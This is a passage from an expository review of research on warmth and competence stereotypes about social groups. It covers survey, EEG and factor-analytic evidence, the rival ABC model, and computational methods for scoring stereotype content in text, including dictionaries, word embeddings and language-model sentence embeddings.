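| Passive harm | Competence −.68 (−.50) | Pity .65 (.41), contempt .48 (.48) |

Of these 24 correlations, 23 were statistically significant, but 15 of the 24 that the theory had not predicted were significant too. Most of those 15 were at the individual level, where the large sample made even weak correlations significant, but some were not weak. Within individuals, warmth correlated more strongly with passive help (.53) than with active help (.47), although the theory assigns passive help to competence. The survey supports the broad pattern better than it supports the claim that warmth and competence predict separate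 kinds of behaviour. Choosing groups to represent the four corners of the map probably made the correlations higher than they would be for an ordinary list of groups.

The researchers conclude that emotions predict behaviour more strongly than stereotypes do. That is clearly true for active harm, which contempt predicted far better than warmth did, and for passive help, which admiration predicted better than competence did. For active help and passive harm, the emotions expected to matter predicted behaviour about as well as the stereotype did, or slightly worse.

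The conclusion also rests on mediation analysis, which tests whether the link between two measures weakens once a third is taken into account. For example, the link between low warmth and active harm disappeared after the researchers controlled for contempt, as expected if seeing a group as cold leads to contempt and contempt leads to harm. But respondents answered all the questions in one interview, so the analysis cannot establish that order. A respondent who knows that Americans attack a group may infer that Americans despise it.

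Envy was the only emotion that did not account for any link between a stereotype and behaviour. The one prediction that failed was also about envy, which was expected to correlate with active harm at the group level. In a smaller follow-up study, the researchers also asked about anger and found that it accounted for the link between envy and harm. They suggest that people usually tolerate an envied group and attack it only when society is under strain and they can blame the group for their troubles. The historical cases fit this account, but neither survey measured behaviour during a crisis.

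Two experiments, with 350 participants in total, again used an invented immigrant group. In the first, the researchers described the group as warm or cold and as competent or incompetent. Participants reported more active help and less active harm towards warm groups, and more passive help and less passive harm towards competent ones. The differences ranged from 0.60 to 0.72 standard deviations, which is medium to large by the usual conventions. In the second, participants were told which emotion the group typically aroused, and their answers again followed the BIAS map, though less strongly for envy and pity than for admiration and contempt. Both kinds of description can therefore affect intended behaviour, but it remains unclear whether emotion matters more, because being told that people despise a group also suggests what the group is like.

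*Warmth and competence stereotypes about immigrant groups in Germany* tested the whole chain from social position to stereotypes to behaviour in one preregistered statistical model. The expected links were significant, but the model as a whole fitted the data poorly. It fitted well only after the researchers added links so that status and threat each predicted both warmth and competence, and both stereotypes predicted behaviour. Because they added these links after seeing the data, the revised model still needs to be tested on new data.

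The American survey measured beliefs about how a society treats people, and the experiments measured what participants said they or others would do. None of this research observed anyone helping, attacking or ignoring a member of a group. The evidence therefore supports the BIAS map well as an account of how people expect stereotypes, emotions and treatment to go together, but less well as a prediction of what people will do.

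### Brain activity

Brain measurements do not depend entirely on what people are willing to report. Cuddy and colleagues use them to defend the prediction about contempt that failed in the immigration experiment. They cite a 2006 study by Harris and Fiske in which groups low in both warmth and competence did not activate the medial prefrontal cortex, an area that normally responds to people, but did activate the insula, an area associated with disgust. Cuddy and colleagues infer that people see these groups as less than human. The insula also responds to pain and other bodily feelings, so its activity is consistent with disgust but does not prove that people felt it.

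Collins, Zhu and Rateau (2024), in *The neural representation of stereotype content*, asked whether brain activity reflects a group's perceived warmth and competence. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and shows when a response occurs more precisely than where. Thirty-six French speakers repeatedly saw the names of 20 groups, such as nurses, accountants and homeless people, and rated how French society views each group. The researchers used each person's ratings to sort the groups into the four combinations of high and low warmth and competence.

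The researchers then compared the pattern of voltages across the electrodes on different trials. From about 200 to 600 milliseconds after a name appeared, patterns were more alike for trials with the same combination of warmth and competence than for trials with different combinations. But groups that shared only their level of warmth, or only their level of competence, produced patterns as different as those for groups that shared neither. If the brain represented warmth and competence on two separate scales, sharing one of them should have produced some resemblance.

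Participants' ratings showed a similar pattern. They tended to rate a group as more like the one they had just seen, but mainly when the two matched on both dimensions. The gap between the ratings of groups that matched on both was 13% smaller when they appeared one after the other. For groups that matched on only one dimension, it was 5% or 6% smaller, which was not clearly different from no effect. Collins and colleagues conclude that people do not process warmth and competence separately.

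The brain patterns in the EEG study may have matched because participants were reading the same words, regardless of what they thought of the groups. To measure similarity within a combination, the researchers randomly divided its trials into two halves, so the same few group names appeared in both, whereas trials from different combinations never shared a name. A better test would compare different groups in the same combination, such as accountants and executives for someone who sees both as competent but cold. Even then, the results could not show whether people think of groups in these terms unprompted, because participants were rating warmth or competence on every trial.

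## Whether two dimensions are enough

Nearly all the studies described so far asked people to rate traits that researchers had chosen, so they cannot show that people mainly think about groups in terms of warmth and competence. Some psychologists have therefore tested whether answers to warmth and competence questions form two scales, and found that they often don't. Others have let people compare or describe groups in their own way, and found warmth and competence alongside wealth, political and religious beliefs, and many less common topics.

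### Testing the two scales

The factor analysis in the 2002 survey was exploratory. In confirmatory factor analysis, which is stricter, the researcher states in advance which questions belong together, then calculates how well that structure reproduces the answers. For the Stereotype Content Model, one factor should lie behind all the warmth questions and another behind all the competence questions. The two factors may be correlated. But if people's answers on "sincere" and "trustworthy" agree more closely than their general view of the group's warmth can explain, the model fits badly.

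Friehs, Kotzur and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the Structural Validity of Stereotype Content Scales*, ran this test on data from 66 publications with 31,673 participants. They tested each group's ratings in each dataset separately, which gave 1,093 tests.

| | English-language data | German data |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 78 | 29 |
| Sets of ratings, one per group in each dataset | 586 | 507 |
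| Sets that fitted the two factors | 204 (35%) | 178 (35%) |
| Datasets with at least one set that fitted | 43 | 26 |
| Sets with averages that researchers could validly compare | 67 (11%) | 58 (11%) |

About two-thirds of the ratings did not fit, although the scales were reliable (averages between .81 and .85). A reliable scale can still measure more than one quality, because questions about two related qualities also produce consistent answers.

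A poor fit does not show how many dimensions there should be. The fit may be poor because there are more than two, or because two of the questions are near-synonyms. Friehs and colleagues also note that many of the samples were smaller than the method requires, which can affect the fit. They do not recommend switching to a rival model, because its scales might do no better. They cite a study of 15 established questionnaires in social and personality psychology, not including the SCM's, in which 76% of the results were mixed or poor.

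The last row of the table concerns measurement invariance, which means that the questions work in the same way for different groups. Researchers test it in three steps:

1. The same questions belong to the same factors for every group.
2. Each question is equally closely tied to its factor for every group. Without this, researchers cannot safely compare correlations between groups.
3. Two groups that people see as equally warm or competent receive the same score on each question. Without this, researchers cannot safely compare averages.

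Suppose people rate nurses and actors equally, at 3.5, for "competent". They also think actors are confident, whatever their ability, and rate them 4.5 for "confident" but nurses only 3.5. The 2002 team's competence scale in Study 3 averaged these two ratings, so actors would score 4.0 for competence and nurses 3.5, even though people think the two groups differ only in confidence.

Only 11% of the sets of ratings passed all three steps, even though Friehs and colleagues required only two questions per factor to behave the same way. Most of the rest had already failed the two-factor test. Of the 349 sets that went on to the invariance tests, 125 (36%) passed.

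A comparison that fails the test may be biased, but the test does not measure the size of the bias. A small bias would hardly matter for the largest differences in the 2002 survey, where the top and bottom clusters in Study 2 were more than two points apart on competence. It could easily matter for groups near the border between two clusters. Friehs and colleagues, some of whose own earlier studies have the same problem, say their results do not invalidate all SCM research.

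### A general opinion behind the ratings

Warmth and competence scales may be hard to separate because people who like a group rate it highly on everything. Sayans-Jiménez, Cuadrado and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in *Extracting the Evaluations of Stereotypes*. They recruited 909 people in two Spanish towns. About a third rated Roma, another third firefighters, and the rest people with Down syndrome. Participants estimated how many members of the group had each of 13 good qualities, from 1 (none) to 7 (all). Four concerned competence, five morality and four sociability.

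The researchers compared three explanations of the answers. In the simplest, a single factor lies behind all 13 traits. In the second, there are three correlated factors, one for each kind of trait. The third is a bi-factor model, in which each answer depends on both a general factor and a specific one:

Rating of a trait = (a × general evaluation) + (b × specific dimension) + error

Here a and b are the trait's weights on each factor. The single-factor model fitted worst for all three groups, so the answers reflected more than liking or disliking. The bi-factor model fitted best, though only slightly better than the three-factor model for the Roma. The table shows how much of the variation shared between traits came from the general factor, and average ratings calculated from the published figures for each trait.

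| Group rated | Competence | Morality | Sociability | Shared variation due to the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roma | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 60% |
| Firefighters | 5.3 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 78% |
| People with Down syndrome | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 57% |

After the researchers removed the general factor, the specific scores contained little reliable information. The reliability of the morality score fell to .38 for Roma, .06 for firefighters and .00 for people with Down syndrome. The competence score remained moderately reliable (.66) for people with Down syndrome, but not for the other two groups.

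Sayans-Jiménez and colleagues interpret the general factor as an overall opinion of the group. To check this, they asked participants to rate the group on scales between opposites such as bitter and sweet, or dark and light. These ratings correlated with the general factor at .49 to .60, which supports the interpretation, though the researchers had expected a stronger correlation. Because all 13 traits were positive, part of the general factor could still come from a habit of choosing high numbers.

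These results are less damaging to the SCM than they may seem, because the analysis compares people who rated the same group. Raters who like people with Down syndrome more rate them higher on everything, but the average ratings still show a mixed stereotype, with sociability more than a point above competence. The factor tests by Friehs and colleagues also compared people who rated the same group. Both studies therefore cast more doubt on using these scales to measure one person's stereotypes than on the idea that groups' reputations differ along two dimensions.

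### Separating morality from sociability

Combining morality and sociability into one warmth score hides the stereotype of Roma as friendly but untrustworthy. Participants thought far more Roma were "open" (4.7) than "trustworthy" (2.9). Averaging all nine morality and sociability traits gives a warmth score of 3.9, close to the competence score of 4.1, so the group would appear unremarkable on a map of warmth and competence.

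Leach, Ellemers and Barreto argued in 2007 that morality and sociability should be separate dimensions. According to the summary of their findings in *A Spontaneous Stereotype Content Model* (Nicolas, Bai and Fiske, 2022), people said their own group's morality mattered more to them than its competence or sociability. Those who identified strongly with their group also saw it as more moral than other members did, but not as more competent or sociable. This evidence concerns people's own groups, whereas the SCM is mostly about how people see others, but later studies of how people judge individuals also found that overall impressions depend more on morality than on sociability.

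The distinction between honesty and friendliness matters for the SCM because the model's definition of warmth starts from intentions. A group's honesty is better evidence of its intentions than its friendliness is, yet the warmth scale in Study 2 of the 2002 survey weighted "friendly" and "trustworthy" equally.

Other researchers have divided competence in a similar way, into ability (being skilled or intelligent) and assertiveness (being confident or determined). A person can be confident without being skilled. Assertiveness is also less clearly positive than ability, since it includes being aggressive or dominant. Together with morality and sociability, these make four facets, two for each of the original dimensions.

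Some factor analyses support four dimensions rather than two. Friehs and colleagues list a 2015 study by Stanciu in which the usual two-factor model fitted the ratings of only one group out of 25, while a model with four factors (trustworthiness, friendliness, efficacy and conscientiousness) fitted 13. The four-factor model still failed for the other 12, and its factors differ slightly from the four facets.

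### Sorting groups by similarity

The facets subdivide warmth and competence, while the ABC model proposes replacing them. Koch's doctoral dissertation, *Good is generally more alike than bad in the information ecology* (2016), describes the research behind the model, including studies done with Roland Imhoff and others. Koch objects that SCM surveys constrain people's answers by suggesting what kinds of groups to name and by asking only about traits already in the theory. Repeating the survey in other countries doesn't solve this. If researchers asked people to rate cars only on top speed and number of airbags, they would find those two dimensions in every country.

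In the first study, 213 Americans each named 40 social groups. Koch and colleagues kept the 80 groups that more than a tenth of participants had named. Another 843 people rated how similar the groups were, two at a time, without being told what to base the comparison on. Each person rated 80 of the 3,160 possible pairs, so each pair received about 21 ratings.

Similarity ratings can reveal what people have in mind when they compare groups. In Koch's example, someone thinking about warmth might see lawyers and maids as alike, because both seem colder than nurses. Someone thinking about competence would put lawyers with nurses, and someone thinking about gender would put nurses with maids.

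The researchers averaged the ratings for each pair and turned them into a map by multidimensional scaling, the method Rosenberg had used for traits in 1968. To interpret the map, they had 620 other people rate the groups on 24 scales with opposite ends, such as "poor" and "wealthy". Sixteen of the scales formed three sets:

- agency, or socioeconomic success, which includes power, wealth, status and confidence;
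- beliefs, from traditional, religious and conservative to modern, science-oriented and liberal;
- communion, which includes warmth, trustworthiness and sincerity.

For each set, the researchers looked for the straight line across the map along which the groups' positions best matched their ratings. In later studies, participants arranged the groups on a screen, putting similar ones close together. The seven studies had 4,451 participants in all.

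Koch and colleagues (2020) found that agency and beliefs had average correlations of .84 and .88 with the map of social groups. Warmth correlated at only .21, because the warm groups tended to be in the middle of the map and the cold ones around the edges. Managers and homeless people were at opposite ends for agency, and punks and religious people at opposite ends for beliefs, but people saw all four as low in warmth. A straight line across the map through the middle therefore runs from cold to warm and back to cold, which produces almost no correlation.

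Distance from the centre describes the pattern better. If agency and beliefs are measured from their averages, the distance is:

Distance from centre = √(agency² + beliefs²)

In the ABC model, a group at +2 on agency and 0 on beliefs is as far from the centre as one at −2 and 0, so both should seem equally cold. Closeness to the centre correlated with warmth at .58, which allows for exceptions such as the groups rated low in status but warm in SCM surveys.

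Agency in this model is close to what the SCM calls status and is not the same as competence. The researchers left out the scales for competence, intelligence and skill because these did not fit neatly into any of the three sets.

The instructions may also have influenced which groups participants named. They contained no examples, but participants did read that some groups are based on "how people behave or see the world", which may have brought political and religious groups to mind. Democrats, atheists, Republicans, Christians, liberals and conservatives were all among the 20 groups named most often, as were the poor, the middle class and the rich. Groups like these are named for their beliefs or wealth, which makes beliefs and wealth an obvious basis for comparing them.

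### Why the two methods disagreed

Koch, Imhoff and other supporters of the ABC model then worked with Fiske, Yzerbyt and other supporters of the SCM to find out why their results differed. They suspected that the cause was averaging ratings across people. If people agree about which groups are rich or conservative but not about which are warm, averaging will preserve the differences between groups in wealth and conservatism but cancel out much of the difference in warmth.

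Four surveys supported this, in the United States, Germany, South Africa and the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. In the American survey, described earlier, people agreed far more about agency than about warmth. The table combines all four surveys and divides the variation in ratings into shared views of how groups differ and personal disagreements about particular groups.

| Dimension | Agreed differences | Personal disagreements |
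|---|---|---|
| Agency | 45% | 32% |
| Beliefs | 37% | 36% |
| Warmth | 12% | 48% |

Tamil Nadu was a partial exception. Differences that people agreed on accounted for only 13% of the variation for beliefs, which was not clearly more than the 6% for warmth. Most of the groups people named there were castes and similar communities rather than political camps.

People disagree about a group's warmth partly because they see groups that resemble themselves as warmer. In a study of 291 Americans, a group's predicted warmth on a scale from 0 to 10 was 3.2 when its beliefs were the opposite of the rater's and 5.7 when they were the same. Similarity in agency had a smaller effect. In an experiment, participants named groups with very traditional, slightly traditional, slightly modern and very modern beliefs, and again rated those closer to themselves as warmer. Other participants named groups they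 trusted or distrusted, and saw the trusted ones as more similar to themselves, so similarity and warmth seem to influence each other. Because participants chose the groups, the groups could also have differed in other ways.

This result may help explain why competition for resources predicted warmth poorly in many countries. A difference in beliefs is closer to a conflict over values than anything the original questions covered, although the two are not always the same.

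In the last two studies, 389 people arranged 30 groups on a screen and then rated them on agency, beliefs and warmth. When Koch and colleagues averaged the data across people first, they found the ABC pattern again. When they compared each person's arrangement with that person's own ratings, warmth correlated with the arrangements about as strongly as agency and beliefs did. In the first of the two studies, the average correlations were .49 for agency, .54 for beliefs and .46 for warmth. As a result, the ABC theorists accepted that people spontaneously use warmth to compare groups, and the SCM theorists accepted the same about beliefs.

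The evidence for warmth is somewhat weaker than these figures suggest. If people see groups as warmer when those groups share their beliefs, their ratings of warmth and beliefs will partly overlap. A progressive person who arranged the groups by beliefs alone would then tend to put the groups they found warm on one side of the screen. We therefore cannot tell from the average correlations how many people were thinking about warmth itself.

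### Descriptions in people's own words

Researchers still need scales to interpret similarity ratings. Nicolas and colleagues, including Fiske, avoided scales by asking people to write down what came to mind. In their first study, 400 Americans listed six characteristics for each of six groups drawn at random from a list of 43. As in the SCM surveys, they did not have to believe the descriptions were accurate. In the second study, 250 people gave a single quick answer for each of 30 groups from a list of 87.

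The researchers sorted the answers with 14 dictionaries, each a list of words on one topic. For example, "friendly" and "unfriendly" both belong to the sociability dictionary. The dictionaries covered 86% of the answers in the first study and 85% in the second. The figures below are estimated percentages of answers on each topic. They add up to more than 100 because a word can belong to more than one dictionary.

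| Topic | Six answers per group | One quick answer per group |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 18.5 | 15.3 |
| Sociability | 16.2 | 11.6 |
| Ability | 15.7 | 18.0 |
| Assertiveness | 14.1 | 13.1 |
| Emotion | 9.3 | 6.4 |
| Status | 9.0 | 11.3 |
| Appearance | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Health | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Beliefs | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| Deviance (how unusual a group is) | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Occupation | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Other topics, such as family and art | 2.0 | 2.4 |
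| Membership of other social groups | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Place of origin | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Not in any dictionary | 13.5 | 15.0 |

The four facets of warmth and competence were the most common topics in both studies. Together they made up at most about 65% of the answers in the first study and 58% in the second. These are upper limits because some words may have been counted twice. Beliefs, one of the two main dimensions of the ABC model, made up a much smaller share. A separate computer analysis grouped words by meaning without using the dictionaries, and it also produced groups about health, appearance, emotion and deviance.

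The results show that a survey limited to warmth and competence would leave out much of what people say about groups. But high coverage does not mean that people use 14 dimensions to tell groups apart, because 14 long word lists, one of them miscellaneous, will cover most of what anybody might write about a group. The topics people raise also depend on the groups, which included drug addicts, homeless people and elderly people.

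Free descriptions also show how much of a group's stereotype concerns a given dimension, which Nicolas and colleagues call representativeness. In their example, people might rate farmers and Christians as equally warm and equally competent, but describe farmers mostly by their competence and Christians mostly by their warmth. Rating scales would miss this difference, because everybody answers the same questions about both groups. In a third study, of 402 people, free descriptions and rating scales together were better than the scales alone at predicting how favourably people thought society viewed each group.

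### Which dimension comes first

The SCM's supporters have mostly responded to these findings by extending the model. They regard morality and sociability as parts of warmth, and point out that the model always included status as a cause of perceived competence. Nicolas and colleagues also argue that the frequency of morality and sociability words in their first study supports the SCM's claim that warmth is the primary dimension.

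However, the same research shows that the order depends on how researchers measure it. When people listed six characteristics, ability words tended to come early and sociability words late. When they gave only one quick answer, ability was the most common topic. So people mentioned warmth more often than competence when they could give several answers, but they did not usually mention it first. According to Nicolas and colleagues, Abele, Ellemers, Fiske, Koch and Yzerbyt made a similar point in a 2021 attempt at integration: the dimension that people process fastest need not be the one they give the most weight, or the one that is easiest to see from a group's label. Koch, Woitzel and colleagues (2026), in *Group stereotypes*, add that people's goals and motives change the order.

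In their 2020 paper, Koch and colleagues also propose that the dimensions people use depend on the task. People may rely on agency and beliefs when they survey many groups from a distance, and on warmth when they judge a few groups they expect to meet. These were suggestions for future research, not results, but they fit each side's approach. The ABC studies asked people to compare dozens of groups, while the SCM starts from the problem of meeting a stranger who may be a friend or an enemy.

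By 2025, members of both camps were using a common list. In *Dimensions of stereotypes about groups*, Yzerbyt, Koch and colleagues (2025) name six dimensions that people commonly use to judge groups: morality, friendliness, ability, assertiveness, status and beliefs. They also link the compensation effect to people's goals, such as being fair, keeping the peace or protecting their own group's image.

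### Conservatives under each model

The choice of model can matter a lot when measuring stereotypes of American conservatives, because their beliefs define them as a group and people disagree strongly about those beliefs.

| Method | What it would record about conservatives | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratings of warmth and competence | A position on the SCM's map | Their political beliefs, and disagreement about how warm they are |
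| Ratings of the four facets | Whether people see them as honest but unfriendly, for example, or assertive but not able | Their political beliefs and their wealth |
| ABC map based on averages | Their place at the traditional end of beliefs, and their social status | Whether people think they are honest or skilled |
| Free descriptions | Which topics come to mind, perhaps religion, age or money | Opinions on topics that people don't mention |
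| Each person's own ratings | Who sees them as warm and who sees them as cold | A single stereotype that everybody shares |

An average can hide disagreement between raters. The figures from the 2020 study describe groups in general, but if they held for conservatives, the most progressive raters would give them about 3.2 out of 10 for warmth and the most conservative raters about 5.7. With equal numbers of both, the average would be about 4.5, a rating that neither side gave. Asking how "society" sees conservatives would not remove the problem, because respondents would have to decide whose opinion counted as society's.

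## Scoring warmth and competence in text

To score how people describe a group in their own words, researchers must decide which words concern warmth or competence, and whether each one places the group high or low. Millions of social media posts are too many to score by hand, so researchers have built word lists and computer models to do it. These tools separate warm descriptions from cold ones, and competent from incompetent, fairly well over a large amount of text, but they are much less reliable for a single sentence. Their scores measure how people write about a group, which can differ from how people rate it in a survey.

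### Dictionaries of stereotype words

The word lists that Nicolas and colleagues used to sort free descriptions come from an earlier paper, *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method* (Nicolas, Bai and Fiske, 2021). The researchers began with 341 seed words from published work on sociability, morality, ability, assertiveness, status, and political and religious beliefs. They marked each word as high or low on its dimension, so "friendly" is high in sociability and "unfriendly" is low, and they added an opposite for any word whose opposite was missing.

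A word's direction can differ from its valence, which is how positive or negative the word is overall. "Aggressive" has a negative valence but a high direction, because an aggressive person is assertive. For beliefs, the choice of direction is arbitrary, with traditional words counted as high and progressive words as low.

When 201 Americans each listed ten characteristics for each of five groups, the seed words alone matched only 20% of the answers. Published studies had used the word "thief", for example, but not "robber". The researchers therefore used WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, to add synonyms, antonyms and other related words automatically. WordNet lists the senses of a word separately, so they could include "warm" as a description of character without adding words about temperature. They also looked through the answers that still had no match and added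 new topics. The final version had 14,449 words in 28 dictionaries. It matched 77% of the original answers, and 84% of the answers from 251 new participants who described groups from the same list.

To score a description, a computer gives 1 to each word that is high in a dimension and −1 to each word that is low, then takes the average. Describing librarians as "friendly", "outgoing" and "shy" gives a sociability score of (1 + 1 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33.

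A dictionary can match most answers and still score them wrongly, so the researchers also checked its scores against human judgements. The 251 new participants had also rated the groups on ordinary scales, and their ratings correlated with the direction scores at .36 for warmth and .30 for competence. These correlations are modest, but they come from individual answers, not from averages over many people. In another check, 245 people judged what six random words from a dictionary had in common. They usually recognised the intended topic, though the sociability words seemed to them almost as much about emotions as about sociability.

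The hardest test of the dictionaries used 500 obituaries, because obituaries consist of whole sentences. Dictionary scores correlated with two readers' judgements at between .24 and .39 for five dimensions, and at only .09 for beliefs. Obituaries nearly always praise the dead, which leaves little variation to detect. Even so, the scores reflected only a small part of the readers' judgements.

### Words as positions

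A dictionary can't score a word it doesn't contain. A word embedding avoids this problem by representing each word as a list of numbers, often 300 of them, which a computer learns from the word's contexts. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The lists work like coordinates, so "friendly" is closer to "warm" than to "stove".

Closeness alone doesn't separate warm from cold, because people use opposites in much the same contexts. "Friendly" and "unfriendly" both describe neighbours, waiters and dogs. Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021), in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, dealt with this by subtracting one set of seed words from its opposite:

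Warmth axis = average of the warm words − average of the cold words

Competence axis = average of the competent words − average of the incompetent words

They then looked for the two scores, w and c, that best rebuild a description from these axes:

Description ≈ (w × warmth axis) + (c × competence axis)

Fraser and colleagues represented each group's description as the average embedding of the words people used about the group. They left out the embedding of the group's name because it would carry associations from the text used to train the embeddings. A score for librarians, for example, therefore reflects a particular set of descriptions rather than the general associations of the word "librarian".

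The following example has two numbers per word instead of 300, and all of them are invented.

| Set of words | Average position |
|---|---|
| Warm | (0.6, 0.5) |
| Cold | (−0.4, 0.1) |
| Competent | (0.3, 0.7) |
| Incompetent | (0.1, −0.3) |

Subtraction gives a warmth axis of (1.0, 0.4) and a competence axis of (0.2, 1.0). Suppose people describe librarians as "knowledgeable", at (0.3, 0.8), and "stern", at (−0.7, −0.04). The average of the two words is (−0.2, 0.38), so the scores must satisfy two equations:

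−0.2 = 1.0w + 0.2c

0.38 = 0.4w + 1.0c

The solution is w = −0.3 and c = 0.5, which puts librarians among the competent but cold groups. Solving for both scores together matters because the axes are not at right angles, and competent words lean slightly towards the warm side. Measured along the warmth axis alone, librarians would score −0.04 and look almost neutral. With 300 numbers per word, two axes can't rebuild a description exactly, so the computer finds the scores that come closest.

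Fraser and colleagues first tested the axes on 3,159 words from the expanded dictionaries. With the best set of embeddings, the axes matched the dictionary's direction for 85% of warmth words and 86% of competence words. These results are less impressive than they sound, because about 70% of the warmth words in the expanded dictionaries are cold, and a program that labeled every word cold would do nearly as well as some of the embeddings they tried.

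### Comparing the map with surveys

Fraser and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, checking whether whole groups landed where surveys had put them. The descriptions came from StereoSet, a collection of stereotypes that American crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) wrote about named groups. Fraser and colleagues found survey results for 24 of these groups. Two-thirds of the 24 landed in the predicted quadrant of the map, compared with about a quarter expected by chance. Nurses came out as warm and competent, managers as competent but cold, and grandfathers as warm but incompetent.

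Some of the mismatches make sense. Surveys rate men as competent but cold, but the crowd workers had described "gentlemen", whom they called polite and considerate. Arabs scored as competent, contrary to the prediction, apparently because words such as "dangerous" and "violent" imply an ability to carry out a plan.

Some of the hits are less convincing. The researchers discarded words that were far from a group's average, to keep only widely shared views. For grandfathers, this removed "wise", which four people had written, and "smart", but kept "feeble" and "antiquated". The filter may therefore have helped make grandfathers look incompetent. People described police officers with two sets of words, one about corruption and racism and the other about strength and heroism. Averaging the words hides this split, as averaging ratings does in a survey.

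The survey benchmark was also imprecise. The team matched "grandfather" to findings about older people in general, and expected "researcher" to be warm based on a study of professors. In a follow-up a year later, they used other surveys and expected researchers to be cold.

### Choosing a counter-stereotype

Fraser and colleagues wanted to use the map to find good counter-stereotypes, meaning descriptions that contradict a stereotype. They cite a comparison of 17 ways to reduce biased thinking, in which methods using counter-stereotypes were the most successful overall.

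Countering a mixed stereotype with its opposite can deny the positive part and leave the negative part in place. If people see engineers as smart but antisocial, it doesn't help to say that engineers can be stupid. When StereoSet workers had to supply an opposing word for each stereotype, they chose a direct antonym only 23% of the time. Their choices often revealed another part of the stereotype. For example, the word closest to the average stereotype of football players was "dumb", but the word closest to the average counter-stereotype was "weak", which suggests that people also think of football players as strong.

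The researchers proposed putting a mixed stereotype in the form "X but Y". X is the most favourable word on the dimension where the group does well, and Y is the least favourable word on the other. The counter-stereotype keeps X and reverses Y:

| Group | Stereotype | Counter-stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | Kind but feeble | Kind and strong |
| Entrepreneur | Inventive but ruthless | Inventive and compassionate |
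| Engineer | Intelligent but egotistical | Intelligent and altruistic |
| Software developer | Intelligent but unhealthy | Intelligent and healthy |

The first three pairs are sensible. The last shows a weakness in the axes, since "unhealthy" is unrelated to whether software developers mean well. The warmth axis seems to measure general unpleasantness as well as coldness. Fraser and colleagues did not test whether any of these phrases change people's minds, and they suggest that professionals such as teachers should make the final choice.

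### Ratings for 26,000 words

Automatic expansion saves labour, but words that are close in meaning can leave very different impressions, as Mohammad (2025) illustrates in *Words of Warmth* with "skinny" and "slender". Mohammad therefore had people rate words directly. Hundreds of English speakers, more than two-thirds of them in the United States, rated over 26,000 words from −3 to 3 for their association with trustworthiness and with sociability. On average, about eight people rated each word for sociability and eleven for trust.

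The averages are very stable. When Mohammad randomly split each word's raters into two halves, the two sets of scores correlated at about .96. A word's warmth score is whichever of its sociability and trust ratings is further from zero. "Uplifting" scores 3 for sociability and 0.67 for trust, so its warmth is 3. This rule lets a word count as warm for suggesting either honesty or friendliness, but it also merges two qualities that the Roma study in Spain found important to separate. Researchers can still use the separate scores.

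The competence scores need more caution because they come from an older list of ratings for dominance, which is closer to assertiveness than to ability. The raters also judged many inanimate objects to be moderately unsociable, so a text full of machinery could score as colder than its writer intended.

Mohammad used the ratings to study American and Canadian posts on Twitter (now X) from 2015 to 2021. A group's warmth score is the percentage of warm words in posts that mention it, minus the percentage of cold words. Posts that mentioned Muslims, Jews or immigrants had low warmth scores. Posts with the word "elderly" were high in warmth and low in competence, as the Stereotype Content Model predicts. "Low" means low compared with other posts, because people use far more warm words than cold ones whatever the subject.

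### Where counting words goes wrong

All these methods can miss what a sentence means. The sentences below are invented.

| Sentence | What a word count records | What the writer means |
|---|---|---|
| Librarians are never friendly. | Librarians are warm | Librarians are cold |
| Oh yes, librarians are *so* friendly. | Librarians are warm | Probably the reverse |
| It's a myth that librarians are unfriendly. | Librarians are cold | The stereotype is wrong |
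| Nurse sharks are unfriendly. | Nurses are cold | Nothing about nurses |

Negation is the easiest of these problems to fix. In *Computational Modeling of Stereotype Content in Text*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2022) replaced word embeddings with sentence embeddings, which represent a whole sentence as one list of numbers produced by a language model. They built the axes from sentences such as "These people are always friendly and smart", then changed "always" to "never" in the test sentences. The best sentence embeddings were right about 96% of the time. Averaging the embeddings of separate words was right only about 10% of the time, far worse than guessing, because changing one word barely moves the average and the negated sentence usually scores much like the original.

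The new method also did better on the sentences that StereoSet's workers had written. It put 82% of 22 groups in the quarter of the map that surveys predicted, compared with 45% for a word count based on the dictionaries. About 60% of the sentences contained no word from the warmth dictionaries, and some of the matches were wrong. The word count counted "poorly educated" as a sign of competence because it matched only "educated", and "looks like an evil scientist" as a sign of friendliness because it matched "like".

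A sentence that repeats a stereotype in order to reject it is harder to classify, and the 2022 tests did not include one. Someone who calls the unfriendly librarian a myth doesn't believe the stereotype but knows that other people do. The right score therefore depends on whether the researcher wants to measure cultural stereotypes or personal ones.

Group names can cause problems even when a method reads the sentence correctly. Mohammad recommends searching for names that have few other meanings. Different names for the same group also attract different writers, so a researcher's choice of name partly determines the result. According to Mohammad, people who write "LGBTQ" tend to see the group more favourably than people who use terms that its members dislike. Fraser and colleagues found that tweets about "old people" and "senior citizens" expressed different stereotypes.

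### Labels for whole sentences

*Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026) presented the first set of sentences that people had labelled for warmth and competence. It has 1,633 pairs, each made up of a social media post and a person or group the post is about. Between four and seven people rated each pair for trust, a second set of people rated it for sociability, and a third rated it for competence, again on a scale from −3 to 3.

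The next table shows how closely the raters agreed and how well the best language model in each test reproduced their average rating. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The last column groups the seven levels into low, neutral and high.

| Dimension | Split-half correlation | Krippendorff's alpha | Exact level | Within one level | Low, neutral or high |
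|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | .76 | .60 | 43% | 91% | 86% |
| Sociability | .68 | .50 | 46% | 92% | 83% |
| Competence | .56 | .30 | 36% | 86% | 74% |

People agreed much less about sentences than about single words, and least about competence. This limits how accurate any model can be, because labels that would change with a different small group of raters are partly noise. No model predicted the exact level even half the time, but the best ones were rarely off by more than one level. The three-level results are less impressive than they look, because always answering "low" would be correct for 58% of the trust labels and 62% of the sociability labels.

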